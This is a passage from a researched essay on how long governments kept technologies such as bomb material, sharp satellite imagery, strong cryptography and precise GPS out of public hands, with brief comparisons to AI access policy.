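The obstacle is fissile material, not secrecy, since the general principles have been public since 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, puts the amount from which someone could make a bomb at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Governments own or license these plants, and guards and inspectors can count and weigh their output. Critics of the nuclear comparison, whose arguments Hatz reviews, object that AI, by contrast, is digital and difficult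 to detect.

The legal controls came later and were weak at first. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and record-keeping meant to show that no nuclear material has gone missing. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a picket fence. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries agreed on which equipment they would sell only under safeguards. Inspections still covered only what a state declared. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. It then drew up a stricter agreement, which applies only in the 140 states that have accepted it.

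Robichaud attributes the small number of nuclear states mostly to states' own decisions. Many could have built a bomb, but alliances offered them protection without one, sanctions discouraged them, and a norm against acquiring one took hold. Forecasters who had underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would get the bomb then overestimated how quickly it would spread to other countries. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear capability by the 1970s.

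Restraint explains why states such as Sweden, which considered a bomb and gave it up, don't have one, but it doesn't explain why groups that wanted a bomb failed to get one. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with nerve gas in 1994 and 1995, also looked for a nuclear weapon and uranium but never got a bomb. For people outside governments, control of fissile material has mattered more than restraint.

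### What the monopoly achieved

American leaders hoped the bomb would give them influence over the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, argued in 1945 for using the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. At the Potsdam conference that July, Truman told Stalin about a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin already knew of it from his spies and showed little reaction.

The monopoly was also less powerful than it sounds. The United States still had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948, most of them about as strong as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Slow propeller-driven bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters. The country did not produce the weapon in quantity for the first few years, so the monopoly was largely over before it had many bombs.

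The United States gained little diplomatically from its monopoly. In 1946 it proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz reports one interpretation, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In June 1948 Stalin cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin, although he had no atomic bomb. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. The western allies supplied the city by air for almost a year until Stalin lifted the blockade.

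The counter-argument is that the bomb prevented something worse. Winston Churchill claimed in March 1949 that Europe would already have fallen to communism without it. Stalin did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin. He also refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1949, then agreed to it in early 1950, after the first Soviet nuclear test. That timing fits the view that the monopoly had restrained him. But in the meantime American troops had left South Korea and the communists had won the civil war in China, and either event could have changed his mind.

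CIA analysts judged throughout these years that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury says later research supports their judgment. This weakens Churchill's claim but doesn't refute it, since fear of the bomb may be one reason Stalin did not plan an attack. The Soviet Union was also exhausted by a war that had killed more than 20 million of its people. Western Europe stayed at peace after the monopoly ended in 1949, so if the bomb deterred Stalin, deterrence did not require an American monopoly.

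The end of the monopoly had a more visible effect on American policy. It helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr notes that Soviet leaders had kept their project secret hoping to avoid that response.

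## How long did governments keep sharp satellite images to themselves?

The United States was the only country with photographs from space for about 20 months. Its first spy satellites, called CORONA, dropped their film by parachute in capsules that aircraft caught in mid-air. After a year and a half of failures, the first film came back in August 1960. It showed more of the Soviet Union than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined, according to ASPRS, the American society for photographic mapping. The first successful Soviet photographic spy satellite, a Zenit, flew in April 1962.

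The public waited much longer, from 12 years to about 45, depending on how much detail people wanted to see.

### What resolution means

Ground resolution is the size of the smallest detail an image shows. At 80 metres, an image shows cities and large fields; at 10 metres, runways and big buildings; and at one metre, cars and the outlines of aircraft. CORONA began with a resolution of 35 to 40 feet according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, or 25 to 40 feet (roughly 8 to 12 metres) according to ASPRS.

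Wavelength and width limit a camera much as they limit a radar's beam. At height h, with a mirror or lens of width D and light of wavelength λ, the smallest detail it can separate on the ground is about

$r \approx 1.22\,\lambda h / D$

WorldView-3, a commercial satellite launched in 2014, has a mirror 1.1 metres wide and orbits at 617 km. For visible light with a wavelength of half a millionth of a metre, the formula gives a resolution of 34 centimetres, close to the 31 that its owner advertised. A mirror 2.4 metres wide at 400 km would give about 10 centimetres. A sharper image requires a wider mirror or a lower orbit, where the thin upper air drags on the satellite and shortens its life. For decades only governments would pay for satellites this sharp, although the physics was in textbooks.

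### The lag at each level

The table compares the first American spy satellite to reach each level of sharpness with the first satellite images about that sharp that the public could buy.

| Resolution | First American spy satellite | First public images | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | CORONA, 1960 | Landsat 1, 1972 | 12 years |
| about 10 m | CORONA, 1960 | SPOT 1, 1986 | about 25 years |
| 2 m | GAMBIT, 1963 | Russian film images, 1992 | 29 years |
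| 1 m | GAMBIT, 1963 | IKONOS, 1999 | 36 years |
| about 30 cm | improved GAMBIT, perhaps around 1970 | WorldView-3, 2015 | about 45 years |

Landsat was a civilian programme of the American government, and SPOT was a French one. Private American companies ran IKONOS and WorldView-3. GAMBIT was a spy satellite that photographed smaller areas than CORONA in finer detail. Spaceflight Now reports that its first version began flying in July 1963, had a resolution of about 3 feet, and flew 38 missions, 28 of which the government counts as successes. The start date in the last row is a guess because the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, describes the resolution of an improved GAMBIT that first flew in 1966 only as better than two feet.

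The figures for film and digital cameras also mean slightly different things. A digital figure usually gives the width of ground that one pixel covers, and an analyst needs about two pixels to tell neighbouring objects apart. A commercial image sold as "one metre" is therefore somewhat less sharp than a film image with the same label, so the true lags may be a little longer than the table shows.

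The lags grow down the table mostly because the spy satellites improved quickly at the start. Their resolution went from about 10 metres to one metre in three years, while the civilian satellites took thirteen. All five American dates fall within about a decade, and the same few decisions about secrecy and cost affected every row. The table therefore counts as one or two cases, not five, in any calculation of the yearly chance of losing exclusivity.

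The Soviet Union followed the United States quickly, even at sharper resolutions. Its Zenit-4 satellite, whose resolution historians usually put at one to two metres, first flew in November 1963, four months after the American GAMBIT. Both governments then kept their best images from everyone else for almost thirty years. The secrecy suited both, and neither had anything to gain by sharing the images with civilians in either country.

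After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia needed money and began selling satellite images with two-metre resolution, which ended governments' exclusive use of images that sharp. The American government still treated its old images as secret, and did not announce the release of some 800,000 CORONA images, taken between 1960 and 1972, until February 1995. By then Russia had been selling images about as sharp as CORONA's best for three years.

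### How the licences worked

In the United States a private company needs a government licence to photograph the earth from orbit. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 authorised the Secretary of Commerce to grant these licences, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, handled the applications. No private imaging satellites existed when Congress passed the Act.

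President Clinton's directive of March 1994 told officials to look favourably on licence applications for satellites no better than those already available or planned on the world market. Companies had to accept that the government could order them to stop collecting or selling images of an area when national security or foreign policy required it, a power that became known as shutter control. Within weeks, the Commerce Department licensed a satellite with one-metre resolution, later named IKONOS.

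Licences could also limit the sharpness of the images a company sold. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could take pictures at 41 centimetres, but its owner had to blur them to 50 for ordinary customers, while the American government received the full detail. This arrangement is the closest in this section to vetted-first access to AI, because one satellite served both groups and the operator decided what each received. The restriction lasted about six years, until the government agreed in June 2014 to let companies sell images as sharp as 25 centimetres. WorldView-3's 30-centimetre images went on general sale in February 2015.

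Foreign competition was the usual argument for loosening the limits. NOAA made this argument in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule that replaced the old system. It said that restrictions on American companies had largely protected national security at first, because these companies were often the only source of such images. But by 2020 more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites, and NOAA estimated that over 250 foreign systems had started work or reached the planning stage since 2006. It also suggested that strict American rules had driven some companies to set up abroad.

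NOAA's licences held American radar satellite companies to a resolution of half a metre while foreign companies sold radar images at 24 centimetres. Letting American companies match that resolution would only have allowed them to catch up, and NOAA wrote that under such a policy American industry was "guaranteed to be no better than tied for first place".

NOAA wanted American companies to lead the market, so it had a commercial reason to stress foreign competition. The record also doesn't show that rivals forced every change. When the government licensed a one-metre satellite in 1994, no foreign company was selling images that sharp. When it allowed 25-centimetre images in 2014, the European company Airbus was seven years away from launching its 30-centimetre satellites. At both resolutions, the United States gave up exclusivity early so that its own companies would win the customers.

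### The 2020 rule

Since July 2020, the restrictions on an American satellite have depended on what is already available elsewhere. NOAA had first proposed to sort satellites by the risk they posed, but companies objected that almost all of them would count as high-risk. The final rule instead has three tiers:

| Who else can produce substantially the same images? | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| A source outside American control (Tier 1) | only what the law requires; no shutter control |
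| Only other American licensees (Tier 2) | shutter control |
| Nobody (Tier 3) | shutter control, and possibly temporary conditions of its own |

A satellite can move down to Tier 1 once a foreign satellite matches its capabilities. NOAA reasoned that restricting American companies does little to prevent harm if the harmful images are available from abroad anyway.

The temporary conditions for Tier 3 last one year and can be extended twice, by a year each time. After that, the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State must ask for more time. The conditions are meant to give the government time to change its own operations, for example by learning to hide things from a new kind of sensor. This is close to Toner's adaptation buffer, but here a government has set a specific length. American officials thought they could justify holding back a new capability for one to three years, far less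 than any lag in the table of resolutions.

### The special limit on Israel

In 1996 Congress set a special limit for Israel alone, barring American companies from selling images of it more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. NOAA set the limit at two metres, so for years American images of Israel and the Palestinian territories were blurrier than those of nearly anywhere else.

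The limit should have moved as foreign satellites improved. Two French satellites called Pléiades, the first launched in December 2011, brought images at about 50 centimetres to the market, and they could photograph Israel. NOAA kept the two-metre limit until the summer of 2020, when it accepted that foreign companies were selling images at 40 centimetres and adopted that figure. The restriction therefore lasted about eight years after its justification had gone. During that time it mainly hampered archaeologists, aid workers and others who relied on American images, since anyone willing to pay a French supplier could get round it.

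The restriction on sharp images of Israel lasted 24 years, until the rule changed, but it was effective for at most about 16 of them.

### What governments still keep

On 30 August 2019 President Trump published a photograph of an Iranian launch site where a rocket had just blown up on its pad. Amateur satellite watchers compared the shadows and the angle of view with known orbits and concluded that an American spy satellite, USA 224, had taken it. They estimated the photograph's resolution at about 10 centimetres. The picture appeared to be a snapshot of a printed page, with glare from the flash, so the original may be sharper.

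The best commercial satellite images at the time showed details of about 30 centimetres. Over almost sixty years, the American government had lost its exclusivity at every level in the table, but it could still see details about a third the size of those in the best commercial images. Its lead was much smaller than in 1972, when the public's 80-metre images were more than a hundred times coarser than those of the improved GAMBIT.

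Trump's picture revealed the capability without giving it to anyone. In March 2025 the American company Albedo launched a satellite designed to take images at 10-centimetre resolution. If it or a successor sells such images, that level of detail will have become public, probably after several decades of exclusive government use, and the government will need something better to stay ahead. But frequent pictures may now be more valuable than sharper ones. Planet Labs, another American company, runs about 200 small satellites that photograph most of the world's land every day. CORONA's analysts had better resolution than some of these satellites provide, but they waited days for their film.

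### Wartime limits in 2025 and 2026

Governments can also take back access that people already have. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images on a US government portal, then restored it within days, after talks between the two countries. In 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the United States bought exclusive rights to IKONOS images of the area for about two months.

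The longest and widest withdrawal followed the start of Iran's war with the United States and Israel in 2026. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days, Columbia Journalism Review reports. Within a week it had extended the delay to fourteen days and the area to all of Iran. The company said then that no government had required this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. But TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that in April Planet cited an American government request when it stopped general distribution "indefinitely until the conflict ends". It still released some images case by case.

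The government asked for the restrictions rather than ordering them, possibly because the 2020 rule does not let it impose shutter control on satellites with foreign equivalents. Such a request can still be hard to refuse. The government is these companies' largest customer, according to the analyst Ollie Ballinger, cited in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, also restricted access but attributed this to its own policies.

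The restrictions probably did more to keep images from the public than from Iran. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped showing. He held that post when the government wrote the 2020 rule, so he was defending a view he already had, but other evidence supports him. The French think tank Ifri (2026) describes how TEE-01B, a Chinese-built satellite officially registered as civilian, was used to choose targets for Iranian strikes in March and assess the damage afterwards. Breaking Defense (2026) found that Airbus was still supplying American news media with pictures of damage in Iran.

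Another frequently cited example is weaker because the source of the images is unclear. MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses images, published detailed pictures of American aircraft and ships at bases in the Middle East. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Planet said it had checked that MizarVision's wartime pictures did not come from Planet's satellites, Vantor said it sold nothing to Chinese customers, and Airbus did not answer. Some of the pictures may have come from a Western satellite, and those would show a leak through a reseller rather than an independent Chinese supply.

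Journalists had used Planet's images to establish the damage to an Iranian school hit early in the war. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, argued in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that withholding such images affected the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. In July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images of Iran taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. People without special permission had waited up to four months for pictures normally available within days. Access to images of the wider region was still only partly restored in late November.

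The United States still had influence over some foreign supply. On 26 May it asked the European Union to delay releasing images from its Copernicus satellites, which are normally free to everyone. On 13 July the EU agreed to hold back images of part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf* and Fakti.bg's *EU to publish satellite images of Gulf of Oman with 24-hour delay*. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers more than 500 km in a day, so the delay makes the images much less useful for attacking one but hardly affects someone counting tankers over a month. The delay does not affect Chinese satellites, and European companies had already been winning business from American ones. Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* reports that some of these European companies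 told SpaceNews in May that energy traders, insurers, shipping companies and news organisations were coming to them for images of the Gulf.

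## How long did governments stay ahead of the public in cryptography?

A mathematician can invent a new encryption method with pen and paper, so a government can lose its lead without a leak, theft or rival factory. In three well-documented cases, governments or companies working with them stayed ahead of open research by roughly three to sixteen years. American limits on exporting strong encryption lasted until 2000, although from 1991 anyone determined to have it could get it for free.

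A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only the intended reader can unscramble it. A key is a secret value that controls the scrambling. Today it is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. With older ciphers, the sender and receiver had to share a key before they could communicate. An army of 1,000 units would need 499,500 keys to give every pair its own, and someone would have to deliver them all safely.

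Public-key encryption removes the need to share a secret key in advance. The receiver makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. Most security on the internet now depends on it.

### The British discovery

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that everyone, himself included, had thought secret communication was impossible without a shared secret, so nobody looked for a way. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report that proposed protecting phone calls by having the listener add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the listener knew what he had added and could subtract it.

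Ellis wondered in bed one night whether the receiver of an ordinary coded message could help scramble it. Within minutes he had proved this was possible in principle. His January 1970 report used imaginary look-up tables that were far too large to build.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them secret and sends out their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number M and computes

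$C = M^N \bmod N$

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The receiver, who knows P and Q, can find a number d such that d × N leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). This recovers the message:

$M = C^d \bmod N$

With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and d is 11. The message 2 becomes 18, the remainder when $2^{35}$ is divided by 35. Dividing $18^{11}$ by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, which is the original message. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7 and so find d, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to split the product of two primes hundreds of digits long.

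Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, then found a way for two people to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. Both know a number x and a large number q. One picks a secret number a and sends $x^a \bmod q$, and the other picks a secret number b and sends $x^b \bmod q$. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, which gives both the same key, $x^{ab} \bmod q$. The eavesdropper sees both messages but can't easily work out a or b.

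Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, in California, reached the same ideas without knowing of the British work. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT then found the method now called RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA.

| Step | At GCHQ | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA or its equivalent | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
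| Agreeing on a key in public | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last figure is too low, because Williamson wrote up his method long after he thought of it. But he found it after his first scheme, of January 1974, so the lead was still under three years.

GCHQ took almost four years to get from the idea of public-key encryption to a workable cipher, while researchers outside government took ten months. Open publication may explain some of the difference. Ellis left the practical side to others because his number theory was weak. Only colleagues with clearance could help him, whereas any mathematician could read Diffie and Hellman. In 1977 Hellman and Ralph Merkle published a type of public-key encryption that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated, though it turned out to be weak.

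GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Dating the end of the lead from that disclosure would make it almost 28 years long, more than four times the real figure. The early dates come from GCHQ's own records, but Diffie, who had the most reason to dispute them, accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

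Being first seems to have brought Britain no practical advantage. In December 1977, an internal GCHQ paper described the method as something people were considering for possible applications. Many of them worried about spoofing, where an impostor sends out his own public key under someone else's name. By then, RSA had been public for eight months. Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his history, so GCHQ may have had some secret use for the method. But if we count from the first working use, as we do for radar, there may have been no exclusive period.

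### A secret way of breaking ciphers

The longest of the three leads was in breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design.

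DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, it mixes the message with bits of the key and then passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes. The mixing uses XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of finding the key by comparing pairs of messages. The attacker gets someone's machine to encrypt two messages, m and m′, that differ in a known way. Both meet the same key bits k, and these cancel out of the difference between them:

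$(m \oplus k) \oplus (m' \oplus k) = m \oplus m'$

The attacker can therefore follow the difference as far as the S-boxes without knowing the key. The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference. An attacker who encrypts enough pairs will find some in which the most likely changes all happened, and can work back from those to the key.

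IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and built DES to resist it. Twenty years later, one of them published the rules for its S-boxes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). One rule was that, of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, no more than 8 could produce the same output difference. Each S-box that a difference passes through therefore multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most a quarter, and ten of them reduce it to at most about one in a million. Other rules made differences spread to many S-boxes.

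Outside researchers rediscovered the technique between 1988 and 1990, so the lead was about 14 to 16 years. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a later version. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, soon published a general account. Their paper *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They later estimated that an attack on all 16 rounds would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, which made it impractical.

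IBM kept quiet after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. According to Coppersmith, publishing the design rules would have revealed the technique and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. This implies that the NSA understood the technique, though he doesn't say when it learned of it. Such knowledge could be valuable, since FEAL's designers, for example, had evidently not protected their cipher against the technique. Nobody outside the agencies knows whether they used it on foreign ciphers in those years.

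Coppersmith was defending his own work against a long-standing suspicion that DES contained a hidden weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how IBM shortened the key from 128 bits to 56 after discussions with the NSA. Biham and Shamir's results support his account of the S-boxes, because a cipher designed without knowledge of the technique is unlikely to have resisted it so well, but they don't settle the complaint about the short key. For 13 years, DES protected banks and other users against an attack they didn't know about.

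### The flaw in SHA-0

In the third case, the NSA announced that it had found a weakness in the Secure Hash Standard of May 1993, later known as SHA-0, but kept the details secret. The standard reduces a message of any length to a 160-bit fingerprint. People who sign documents electronically usually sign the fingerprint, so two messages with the same fingerprint, called a collision, would let someone move a signature from one to the other. Finding a collision by trial and error should take about $2^{80}$ attempts.

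On 22 April 1994 the American standards agency NIST announced that NSA researchers had discovered a minor flaw in the Secure Hash Algorithm, which the NSA had designed. That July, NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) gave the correction, a one-bit shift in a single line, but did not explain the attack that made it necessary. The corrected version, SHA-1, replaced the original in April 1995.

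The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang found an attack on SHA-0 in 1997. A year later, Chabaud and Joux independently published one in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. Their attack needed about $2^{61}$ attempts, half a million times fewer than trial and error. It gave no advantage against SHA-1, which strongly suggests that they had found the flaw the NSA had corrected. The NSA's lead was three or four years from the announcement, plus however long it had known about the flaw before that. No one produced an actual collision until 2004.

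The correction showed outsiders which line to study, so the lead might have lasted longer if the NSA had said nothing. Agencies can do this when they keep a software flaw for their own use, but everyone relying on the standard would have stayed exposed. The attack became public because a second government's researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux of a French military electronics centre, chose to publish it.

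Governments' leads in cryptography may have shrunk over time, but the evidence is weak. The lead was about 15 years for a discovery of the 1970s and about four for one of the 1990s. There is good reason to expect a decline, because few people outside government studied ciphers in 1974, and DES and public-key encryption then set off what Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, called an explosion of papers, books and conferences. But the lead in public-key encryption was also short, and it began in the 1970s too. The two discoveries also differed in difficulty, since a general technique is harder to find than a flaw that someone has already pointed to. Finally, the comparison leaves out any method that the NSA or GCHQ still has to itself.

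### From controlling ideas to controlling products

The NSA first tried to slow the research itself. According to Vermeer, it tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography. An NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers could break export law. The talk went ahead after Stanford took legal advice, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The agency also had a secrecy order placed on a Wisconsin professor's patent application. It then hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA for comment.

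Encryption products were easier to control. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed an export licence naming the product and the foreign customer. No law limited the use of encryption inside the United States, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a separate, stronger version for the home market was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting something worse. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version everywhere.

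The limits depended on the length of the key. Someone trying every possible key of n bits must test up to

$2^n$

keys, so each extra bit doubles the work. In 1992 the government agreed to speed up approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could try all of those, about a trillion, in roughly a month. The 56-bit keys of DES would have taken the same computer 65,536 times as long, or more than 5,000 years.

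In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press had meanwhile published the program's source code as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the book.

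The US government next planned to allow strong encryption but keep a way in. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, used an 80-bit key, and federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into two parts. With every message, the chip sent a data field that let the agencies recover the key for that conversation, and a receiving chip would not work unless the field passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories found that the check was only 16 bits long. A user could try random fields until one passed, on average after 65,536 attempts, and then use Clipper's encryption without giving the agencies access. Few people bought the chip anyway.

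Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court, arguing that publishing source code was free speech. He won in the district court in 1996 and on appeal in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Other federal courts had rejected similar arguments, so the constitutional question stayed open.

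### How the export limits ended

In October 1996 the government allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop products that would let the authorities recover keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. Since January 2000, companies have been able to export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

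Encryption software was very hard to contain because copying it costs almost nothing. A program needs no scarce ingredient like fissile material, and one copy abroad is enough to supply everyone there. Open source software made control harder still, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an operating system that had left the United States without it.

Copying let determined users get round the export rules, but the rules stayed in force for almost nine years after PGP appeared. Commercial and political pressure ended them. Online trade needed encryption, and American companies feared losing customers to foreign ones. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which they couldn't do if the rules kept its encryption weak. In Europe, reports of ECHELON, an American-led listening network, had turned governments against American policy. In Congress, a bill to loosen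 the controls had got through five House committees, although two of them had made it much more restrictive. Diffie and Landau point out that Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change in September 1999, needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign.

Under the law on munitions, officials could also refuse a licence for encryption that a customer could easily buy elsewhere. The law had no equivalent of the 2020 rule for satellites, which eases restrictions once foreign companies offer the same images. When the Commerce Department took over most of these licences in 1996, the President exempted encryption from the department's usual duty to take foreign supply into account.

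### Did the limits buy time?

The case for the export limits is that they were only meant to delay the spread of strong encryption. The National Research Council reached this view in *Export Controls* (1996) after talking to senior officials, who accepted that they would eventually be able to read less of the world's communications. By that standard, the policy had some success. Diffie and Landau, who opposed it, wrote that it had worked for forty of its fifty years, and that in 2000 encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications.

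PGP did less damage to this aim than it might seem. Intelligence agencies collect messages in bulk, and their equipment has to select the ones worth recording within a fraction of a second. Encrypted messages stand out when only a few people encrypt, but if most people do, even with 40-bit keys, the equipment can no longer pick out the messages that matter. The agencies therefore benefited considerably from each year that most people didn't bother with encryption, even though anyone with something to hide could have it. Vermeer likewise judges that the controls very probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption but didn't stop motivated users, who may have been the ones the agencies worried about most.

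The export rules were not the only cause of the delay. For about the first 25 years after the war, hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, so it was easy to keep from the public. Patents also held back public-key methods. O'Reilly describes them as a major barrier to most people and companies for two decades, and the patent on Diffie and Hellman's key exchange expired only in April 1997. Encryption was also hard to build into computer systems and of little use until most other people had it too. I don't know of any estimate that separates these causes. The rules probably mattered most in the 1990s, when companies wanted to sell strong encryption but could not freely export it.

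The delay also weakened security in the United States. Because products had to work with exported versions, engineers added weak "export-grade" encryption to technical standards as an option, and many systems kept it after the law changed. American officials were still warning about the resulting flaws in 2015. In 2023 researchers found similar weaknesses in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries.

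## How long did the United States hold back precise GPS from civilians?

The United States deliberately made its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate for civilians for about ten years, from March 1990 to May 2000. Within five months, civilians on part of the New York coast could remove most of the added error. By 1995, civilians could do so in most populated parts of the world.

### How a receiver finds its position

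GPS has at least 24 satellites, which carry atomic clocks and broadcast coded radio signals. A receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until it matches the one arriving from a satellite. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, which the receiver multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. A signal from a satellite directly overhead takes about 67 thousandths of a second to arrive. If the timing is wrong by a millionth of a second, the distance is wrong by 300 metres.

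The satellites also broadcast their own orbits, so three distances would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. Receivers have cheap clocks, so they use a fourth satellite to find out how wrong the clock is. For satellite i, a receiver measures

$\rho_i = d_i + c\,b$

where $d_i$ is the true distance, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The clock error is the same for every satellite, so four measurements give the receiver its latitude, longitude, height and clock error.

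GPS satellites send a civil signal that anyone can use and a more precise signal for the military. The designers expected the civil signal to give positions to within about 100 metres, but in tests in the 1970s it was accurate to within 20 to 30 metres. According to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House, this unexpected accuracy led to the policy of restricting the civil signal.

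### The added error

The restriction, called Selective Availability (SA), made the satellites broadcast slightly false information. It worked partly by varying the timing of their clocks and partly by altering the orbits they reported, as National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains. A civilian receiver then measured

$\rho_i = d_i + c\,b + e_i$

The added error $e_i$ had to differ between satellites, because a receiver would have treated an equal error on all of them as a fault in its own clock and removed it. The errors followed a secret pattern, and military receivers held cryptographic keys that let them calculate and remove it. Civilians could not quickly average the errors away, because the errors drifted too slowly.

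With Selective Availability (SA) on, a civilian receiver was within about 100 metres of its true position 95% of the time. *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A*, issued by the government when it ended the policy in May 2000, said accuracy would improve to better than 20 metres. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that 95% of readings at a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, fell within 45 metres on the last full day of SA and within 6.3 metres two days later. Most users would have got less accurate readings, because the station's receiver corrected for delays in the upper atmosphere and ordinary receivers of the time could do so only in part.

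### Ten years, with a gap

The military turned on Selective Availability (SA) on 25 March 1990. Surveyors had been buying GPS equipment since the mid-1980s, so the policy took away accuracy that some civilians already had.

Less than six months later, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the military turned SA off again because its own troops needed the civil signal. It had too few military receivers, so the Pentagon bought about 13,000 civilian ones from two companies. Pace and colleagues report that close to 90% of the GPS receivers used in the war were commercial. Some soldiers had brought their own or received them from their families, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. The military could not turn SA off for just one region, so Iraq got the better signal too.

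The military restored SA on 1 July 1991, and reduced it once more when American troops began occupying Haiti in 1994. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton announced that SA would end that night. Shortly after 04:00 GMT on 2 May, the satellites stopped adding the error. Existing receivers became more accurate within a minute or two, without modification.

### How differential GPS removed the error

Anyone who knows a receiver's exact position can measure the error in the GPS signals it receives. Differential GPS uses that measurement to correct other receivers nearby.

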